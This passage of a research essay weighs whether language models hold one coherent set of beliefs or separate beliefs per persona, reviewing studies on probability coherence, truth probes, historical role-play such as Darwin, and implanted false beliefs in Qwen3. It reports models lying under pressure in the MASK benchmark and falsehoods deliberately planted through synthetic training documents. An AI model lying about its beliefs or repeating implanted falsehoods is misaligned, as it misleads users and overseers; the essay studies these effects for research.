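Some of the difference comes from which models were tested. Most of those in Pal and colleagues' study were much less capable than the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's, and the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were also erratic. A model's size matters as well as its age. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models with at most 12 billion parameters on simple decisions with stated costs. The models often chose actions that didn't follow from the probability they gave in the same answer, and they changed that probability when only the costs had changed. Bryan Wilder co-wrote both this paper and the one with Smolin, so the two studies are not fully independent.

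Yamin and colleagues then trained the small models on examples that paired each model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it. The training made the models' decisions substantially more coherent, even in subject areas it hadn't covered, though it didn't correct their opinions about the cases. This suggests that much of the original incoherence came from a lack of skill at making decisions, and can be explained without assuming that a model contains several believers.

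Reasoning before answering also makes a large difference. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models invented proteins to identify from laboratory measurements. After one measurement, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidates were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% when it had to answer immediately, and exactly the right figures when it could reason first. In the diabetes test, the models had to reply with a single letter, whereas Smolin and Wilder let models reason before every answer.

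The studies also set different standards for coherence. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 sets of forecasts and counted any deviation from the rules of probability as a failure. They asked about an event and its opposite, about the same event in different words, and about a series of ever stricter thresholds. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the failure rate was above half for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, put the chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by September 2026 at 35% and the chance of no such action at 88%. It also gave Russia a higher chance of controlling at least 75% of the Donbas than of controlling at least 70%, which is impossible because the first outcome includes the second.

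A model can fail this kind of test every time and still do very well on concordance. Suppose it gives three events probabilities of 10%, 40% and 80%, and gives their opposites 95%, 65% and 25% in separate chats. Each pair adds to 105%, so all three fail. Yet the answers are in exactly the right order, and one hidden number for each event closely predicts all six. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) draws the same distinction in theory, noting that an agent's beliefs can explain its decisions without forming a valid probability distribution.

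The Taiwan forecasts total 123%, which is too large a discrepancy to dismiss as rounding and would also fail the more tolerant standard that Paleka and colleagues used for forecasts. The forecasts may be inconsistent because the questions came without evidence, so the model had to come up with its own considerations in each chat. In Smolin and Wilder's study, every prompt about a case contained the same evidence, which would tend to keep the answers consistent.

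When Filbry and colleagues asked the related questions in the same chat, failures fell to 3 out of 30 for Gemini and 1 out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models know the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that different conversations share. This would fit the version of the many-believers view that treats each conversation as a believer. But the improvement is weak evidence for that version, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% could subtract it from 100%. The claim that conversations share no lasting representation also seems too strong, given how well answers in one context predicted answers in another in Smolin and Wilder's experiments.

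### Larger models pass more consistency checks

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend across a wider range of models. They needed to establish what a model believes before they could say whether it was lying, so they asked a neutral question about each fact three times and, where the answer was yes or no, added two indirect questions about related details. If the answers didn't agree, they recorded the model as having no belief about that fact. Larger models gave consistent answers more often.

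Earlier evidence was less clear. In 2024, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* tested whether models accept what follows from their own answers. It found no clear trend, and an older, smaller Claude model did best. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule. It tested only models without the second phase of training, so the Assistant persona can't have caused the improvement.

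Knowledge probably explains part of the trend in MASK. A model that has learned the US poverty rate will give the same figure each time, while one that hasn't may give different figures. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power were much more accurate. We can't assume that such models are also more consistent on questions with no accepted answer, such as whether it is all right to lie to spare a friend's feelings.

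Strong models still contradict themselves when a prompt gives them a reason to. Ren and colleagues pressured models to state something false, such as to protect a company's reputation. The ten models they list contradicted their own neutral answers in 27% to 63% of cases. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its reply matched their verdict 84% of the time. It therefore seems more likely that the model has one set of beliefs and sometimes lies about them than that it holds different beliefs under pressure, although the Assistant could also be disowning what the model said in another role.

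### What remains for many believers to explain

If strong models are coherent across contexts without a persona prompt, there are fewer contradictions for the many-believers view to explain. Many contradictions in weaker models have simpler explanations, such as poor decision-making or too little reasoning.

Coherence without an assigned persona is compatible with the view that each persona has its own beliefs, since the Assistant is itself a persona and should be coherent too. But the single-believer view predicts the same result with fewer believers, so this coherence gives no reason to prefer the more complicated theory.

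It also makes the first prediction of the many-believers view harder to test, because a persona prompt can't remove many contradictions from a model that makes few. Separate forecasts made without supporting evidence are a more promising test, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B still contradicted themselves often on those. If they did so because a different character answers in each chat, fixing the persona should bring the sum of the probabilities of an event and its opposite closer to 100%. If the model instead happens to draw on different considerations in each chat, fixing the persona should make little difference, and giving every chat the same evidence should help much more.

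## False beliefs taken on in role-play

A good way to test whether a persona is a second believer, distinct from the Assistant, is to use a claim that the persona would accept and the Assistant would reject. A believer should reason from the claim and stand by it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested both predictions and also measured what the model represented as true while it played the role.

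### What Darwin got wrong

It is hard to say what a fictional villain is supposed to believe about physics. The mistakes of past centuries are well documented, though, and today's models know the corrections. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore used 15 personas from history. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 short statements of each of several kinds. The researchers' own summary gives these examples for Darwin:

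| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement. They cover similar topics and are equally false, but Darwin would have believed only one kind. If playing Darwin merely made a model more likely to accept false statements in general, it would accept more of both kinds.

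Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, which took on each persona in four ways:

- *Prompting*: a description of the person's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- *Examples*: up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, in the first person but without the name.
- *Fine-tuning*: extra training on 300 replies written in character, with the persona prompt also present during the tests.
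- *Character training*: a longer process that trains the model to prefer replies in keeping with the character's voice and outlook over its own usual ones, and then to describe itself as the character. The persona prompt was again present during the tests.

The prompt alone made the model identify as the persona every time. A judge model also rated how well its answers to broad questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fit the persona. The answers averaged 59 out of 100 with a prompt, 87 after fine-tuning and 5 without a persona. Weak signs of belief therefore can't be explained by the model ignoring its role.

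### "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

In the *challenge test*, the researchers wrote a false claim into the conversation as though the persona had just made it. A user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model then classed the persona's answer as a defence, a retraction, a hedge or an incoherent reply. In the *reasoning test*, the user instead asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. For instance, if light needs an aether to travel through, it shouldn't be able to cross a space without one.

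The fine-tuned personas defended their era's falsehoods 14% of the time, the matched falsehoods 0.5% of the time, and claims that were true and accepted in their era 65% of the time. They reasoned from their era's falsehoods in 35% of cases. For prompting alone, the paper shows these rates only as bars in a chart, but according to the summary, defence of the era's falsehoods increased with the depth of the method, which puts prompting at the low end.

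In one retraction, a model fine-tuned to play Darwin withdrew its claim that light travels through the aether. When challenged, it replied in character that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This fits the persona well, because the prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, and a modest naturalist might well defer to experts on light.

However, modesty can't easily explain the difference between 14% and 65%. Darwin would have accepted both the truths and the falsehoods of his era, so he had no obvious reason to give up the falsehoods more readily. The model seems to have used knowledge that Darwin didn't have to decide which claims to drop. Darwin may have been more confident in natural selection than in the aether, and the two sets of statements were not closely matched. But half of each set concerned the persona's own field, so confidence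 is less likely to explain the whole difference.

The reasoning test is more direct evidence about coherence. If a persona asserts a claim and then answers as though it were false, it has contradicted itself within a single conversation, which counts against both the persona and the conversation versions of the many-believers view. The within-persona contradiction rate on these questions could be as high as 65%, although that figure includes hedges and incoherent answers. The test may also produce more contradictions than an ordinary conversation would, because the researchers supplied the first claim, and a persona might have stuck more often to a claim it had put in its own words.

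Oddly, the personas reasoned from falsehoods more often than they defended them. Sycophancy may explain this, since a challenge encourages the model to give way, and the personas failed to defend even the era's true beliefs 35% of the time. The low defence rate therefore understates how much the personas believed the falsehoods, and the reasoning test, which applies no such pressure, is probably fairer.

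### Looking for truth in the activations

A *truth probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Sturgeon and colleagues showed the model 800 true and 800 false statements with no persona, and recorded the activations at the end of each statement. They then fitted a weight to each activation so that a weighted sum separated the true statements from the false ones:

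score = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

Here the *a*s are activations, the *w*s are their weights, and *b* is a constant. The same weights give a score to any new statement. Scores from different models aren't on the same scale, so the researchers converted them:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) ÷ (average for true statements − average for false statements)

A calibrated score of 0 means that the probe scores a statement the same as an average falsehood, and 1 means that it scores it the same as an average truth. The *lift* is the change in this score after the model takes on a persona. Because training can alter how a model encodes truth, each trained model had its own probe.

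Fine-tuning raised the score for falsehoods the persona would have believed by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were true in the persona's era and still are. The falsehoods must have started at about 0.38, so the model already represented the old theories as more truth-like than ordinary falsehoods before it took on a persona. This may be because so many books once presented them as fact.

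The study also reports a *protection gap*, which compares the two kinds of falsehood:

protection gap = change for falsehoods the persona would believe − change for falsehoods it would reject

On the uncalibrated scale, the gap was 0.86 for prompting, 0.46 for 32 examples, 0.93 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for character training. These figures don't mean that the persona's falsehoods came to look true, even if they look large beside a lift of 0.05. In one layer of the model, a persona prompt lowered the average score of the believed falsehoods by 0.91, of the rejected ones by 1.88, and of simple truths that hold in every era by 2.38. Formatting can shift all the scores at once, so only the differences between them are informative. These differences indicate that playing Darwin has some selective effect on how the model represents Darwin's errors.

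It is less clear how much of this effect is specific to Darwin. In the same layer, 32 facts about the persona's own life produced a gap of 0.88. Facts about the other personas' lives produced a gap of 0.67, about three quarters as large, and encyclopaedia entries on unrelated subjects produced one of about 0.35. The gap was also positive for all 15 personas, including some of the more obscure ones, which the examples never got the model to identify as. A general impression that the text is about the past may be enough to produce much of the gap. On a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, however, only the matching facts produced a positive gap.

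A persona with Darwin's outlook should also doubt what Darwin would have doubted. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant sign that prompting, examples or fine-tuning made the model doubt modern truths the persona would have rejected, such as continental drift, more than truths it would have accepted. The two sets of truths were not closely matched in topic, which weakens the comparison, but the result suggests that the model kept its present-day knowledge while playing the role.

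### Training that goes deeper

Character training had much larger effects. The table compares it with fine-tuning and with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. All figures are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Falsehoods defended | Reasoning that followed from them | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
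| Fine-tuned persona | 14% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Character-trained persona | 62% | 70% | 0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The character-trained personas still hardly ever defended the matched falsehoods, so they were not simply stubborn. On Llama, character training also lowered the scores of modern truths that the persona's era rejected, which the lighter methods had not done. Qwen 3 8B changed in the same direction but by less. It defended 42% of the era's falsehoods and reasoned from 54%, with a lift of 0.09.

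The size of the internal change is uncertain. For Llama, the calibrated protection gap after character training was 0.20 with a retrained probe and 0.04 with the original probe. When the researchers kept the original probe's weights but recalibrated its scale on the trained model, the gap was 0.39. All three figures are positive, so the direction is fairly certain, but the largest is almost ten times the smallest.

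The emergent-misalignment figures aren't strictly comparable, because they concern different falsehoods. The lift is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the behavioural figures cover 13 subjects. These models also defended false claims about harmless matters, so part of their firmness was a general reluctance to back down. The figures are useful here mainly because they show that the probe can register a large change, which makes the small lift in fine-tuned personas hard to attribute to an insensitive probe.

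The probe and the behavioural tests don't measure quite the same thing, though. Character-trained personas defended falsehoods slightly more often than the misaligned model did, even though their probe scores rose less than half as much. The fine-tuned personas were more likely to defend the claims whose probe scores rose most, but the correlation was only 0.15.

### Truthfulness that comes with a character

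The idea that a persona can affect what a model treats as true predates these experiments. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how models learn to tell truth from falsehood when their training data isn't labelled as true or false. They proposed that truthful writers share features, such as formality, and that a model that learns to recognise such writers can imitate them on subjects where it has seen both true and false claims.

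Researchers trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on truthful answers to questions that often attract popular misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to other questions, which had no facts in common with the training questions, rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it, so practice at answering questions wasn't the cause. But on a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

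A probe could also predict from the question alone, somewhat better than chance, whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The later probe used on Darwin instead tests whether the model represents a given statement as true.

In a further experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained a tiny network on arithmetic written by invented authors, who each used the right or wrong meaning of various symbols. When the same authors were reliable on every symbol, a probe could predict fairly easily whether the network's next answer would be correct, even for symbols the probe hadn't been trained on. This was harder when different authors were reliable on different symbols. The network needed a recognisable group of truthful authors to learn a general notion of truthfulness.

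These results suggest that a model can switch between a truthful character and a misinformed one, which gives the many-believers view a plausible mechanism. They don't show that the misinformed character believes its errors. A single believer that had learned when to tell the truth and when to repeat popular mistakes would also change its answers on unrelated questions after a little training.

### Telling a model what it wrongly believes

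A 2026 experiment, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, separated what a model knows from what its persona supposedly believes. The researchers generated about 20,000 documents describing a mistake attributed to Qwen3. In one version, the documents described Qwen3 as believing that pyruvate dehydrogenase, a group of enzymes that helps cells release energy, works without lipoic acid, and made clear that this was false. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages, and then asked it about the enzymes.

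The experiment was meant to distinguish two hypotheses. On the *predictor* hypothesis, the model works out what Qwen3 would say, so it should reproduce Qwen3's mistake, but only when answering as Qwen3. On the *just-persona* hypothesis, the model has no predictor separate from the persona. The persona has all the model's knowledge and wants to be helpful, so it should give the right answer under any name.

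After training, the model reported that Qwen gets the chemistry wrong, whichever name the prompt gave it. It made the mistake itself more often when told it was Qwen3 than when told it was Claude or given no prompt, and most often when told to role-play Qwen3 as well as it could. In two answers picked to show the contrast, the model as "Qwen" denied that lipoic acid was needed and invented a chemical mechanism to replace it, while as "Claude" it correctly explained why lipoic acid was essential.

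The model's answers as Qwen contradict each other, which counts against seeing Qwen and Claude as two believers in one model. Asked as Qwen which AI model is wrong about these enzymes, it named the Qwen family and called the need for lipoic acid a well-established fact. In another context, the same persona asserted the claim that it described here as Qwen's error. A coherent believer can admit to past mistakes, or to having some mistakes it can't identify, but it can't keep believing a particular claim that it recognises as false.

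Qwen3 adopted a mistake that could hurt someone less than it adopted the harmless one. One set of documents described the model as believing that nickel carbonyl, a highly toxic compound, forms only under hot industrial conditions, when it can form at room temperature. A persona that sincerely believed this claim would see no danger in repeating it, so the lower adoption suggests that whatever produced the answers still represented the claim as false. The researchers compare this to an actor with values of its own.

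*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. It proposes harmful beliefs as a partial test, because a model may refuse to play a part it considers harmful. The test would fail if harmful claims were simply less plausible, though the Qwen3 researchers doubt that this explains their result.

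There were exceptions. The model hardly adopted one harmless mistake, about haemoglobin. When the documents described Qwen3 as believing that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the model repeated the error as often under the name Claude as under the name Qwen3, perhaps because the misconception is already common.

When the researchers put a sample of the documents in the conversation instead of training on them, the model learned that Qwen3 was supposed to be mistaken but didn't make the mistake under any prompt. The set-up was artificial, since the user began by sending many documents about the model's own errors, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a model predicts its persona from whatever information it has. The trained model showed the false belief after 500 training steps when it answered without reasoning, but took more than 3,000 steps to reach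 the same level when it could reason first.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* concludes that the model is partly predicting its persona but is mostly just Qwen3. Even the behavior that looks like prediction may come from the model treating "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as the documents describe. The researchers suggest training the model to identify as a persona without a prompt and then repeating the test.

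### Characters who know too much

To play a character accurately, a model must also withhold what the character wouldn't know. In another part of the Qwen3 experiment, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and also that Qwen3's knowledge stops in October 2024. A model that predicted Qwen3's answers well would say, when answering as Qwen3, that it didn't know those facts. With the two ordinary Qwen3 prompts, the model refused to answer only 5% or 6% of the time, compared with 2% when prompted as Claude and 0% without a prompt. Even when told to role-play Qwen3, it refused only 17% of the time.

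The same weakness appeared earlier with fictional characters. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,895 test questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, with each character fixed at one moment in the story. Harry Potter in his first year at school shouldn't know whom he will marry. Hermione shouldn't claim to have seen Harry receive his invisibility cloak, because she wasn't there. Some questions contained a mistake about the character's past, which the character was supposed to correct.

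Ahn and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, often had characters reveal things they couldn't have known. Separate checks on when an event happened and whether the character was present helped, but they didn't solve the problem.

Leaks like these suggest that every character draws on one store of knowledge, but they are weaker evidence for a single believer than they may appear. If a model playing 11-year-old Harry mentions his wife, it may have selected the adult Harry by mistake, and the adult Harry's beliefs could be perfectly coherent. The model has then failed to stay in the assigned persona, but the character is incoherent only if he also insists that he is 11.

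Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *Personascope* (June 2026), give an example of a character who tries to explain such a leak. They had models play Voldemort, the villain of the same books, and answer a question about the programming language Python, then asked the models whether their knowledge of Python after 1991 had limits. A fine-tuned Voldemort insisted that he must have mastered the language on his travels. This is unfaithful to the books but coherent, because it gives the character a past that explains what he has just done. Such inventions depend partly on how the question is worded. The score on one measure of these explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones.

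*Personascope* measured how firmly a model maintains its identity as a persona, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 with a two-sentence prompt and 0.72 after fine-tuning. The scale covers, for example, whether "Voldemort" still claims to be Voldemort when asked to step out of character. These results seem to conflict with those for Darwin, but a model can keep a persona's identity while changing the persona's beliefs, as it did when Darwin gave up the aether. Models also differ in how readily they take on personas. With a prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96.

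When the prompt said only "You are Lord Voldemort", without an instruction to answer in character, GPT-4.1's answers showed much less of Voldemort's harmful outlook. A measure of that outlook fell from 0.64 to 0.18, although the model's identity score remained high at 0.85. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the instruction to answer in character brings the persona's values into the model's behaviour. The result is easier to explain if the model is performing a role as directed than if the name alone makes it hold Voldemort's beliefs.

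### Whose beliefs the tests measure

The retractions favour the single-believer view, because they followed modern knowledge more closely than they followed the historical figure's beliefs. The fine-tuned personas often retracted a claim without leaving the role, so the challenge probably did not merely bring back the Assistant. An actor who knew modern science and was asked to improvise might also retract claims while staying in character.

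Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla tried to lead models into contradicting facts they had already accepted. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, resisted on all five subjects tested, including the shape of the Earth, and explicitly distinguished adopting a premise from revising a belief. A model that can accept a premise for the sake of argument can presumably also accept one for a role.

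Someone who thinks a model contains many believers can object that the probe was trained to separate true statements from false ones, by today's standards, while the model was playing no particular persona. It may therefore detect what the model represents as true but miss what Darwin believes, which could be stored in a different form. Some evidence supports this possibility. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish falsehoods a persona would believe from those it would reject. That probe was 95% accurate, and the pattern of activations it used was almost unrelated to the truth probe's.

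So the model represents something close to "Darwin would have believed this". But a historian of science can represent that too without believing in the aether. The second probe might also be distinguishing respectable old theories from plain errors, which requires no persona. The study didn't test whether this pattern influences what the persona goes on to say, and without such a link the pattern is weak evidence of belief.

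The truth probe can also respond to what the model has just read. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) introduced the challenge and reasoning tests that Sturgeon and colleagues adapted, to measure how deeply a model believes facts that researchers have implanted in it. Anthropic's account of the work reports that ordinary truth probes often classified an implanted falsehood as true, whether the model had learned it from a prompt or from training. Other probes made this mistake less often because they had been trained partly on implanted facts labelled by whether they were actually true. The only falsehoods these probes classified as true were the most plausible of those implanted through training.

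An ordinary probe's reading is therefore not a direct measure of belief, which weakens the evidence on both sides. The rise after character training might reflect familiarity with a claim more than belief in it. The rise after fine-tuning might be small only because the 300 replies contained little about physics or medicine, since the training questions were general, such as whether people can truly change.

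The defender's better argument is that character training changed the results on every measure. Character-trained personas usually defended their era's falsehoods and reasoned from them, and the probe rated those falsehoods as somewhat more true. If prompting and light fine-tuning produce only a rough version of Darwin, they are a poor test of whether a fully developed persona could believe such falsehoods. The researchers make a related point about contradictions in their summary. If taking on a persona can change what a model represents as true, a model that contradicts itself between contexts may have changed its beliefs rather than lied. This applies better to character-trained models than to prompted ones, in which the change was small.

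However, character training changes the model itself. It may have given the Darwin persona its own beliefs, or it may have made a single set of scientific beliefs, shared by all personas, less accurate. Testing the same trained model as the Assistant would help distinguish these possibilities, because the Assistant should still reject the aether if the two personas have separate beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues always tested these models with the persona prompt in place, so their results fit both possibilities.
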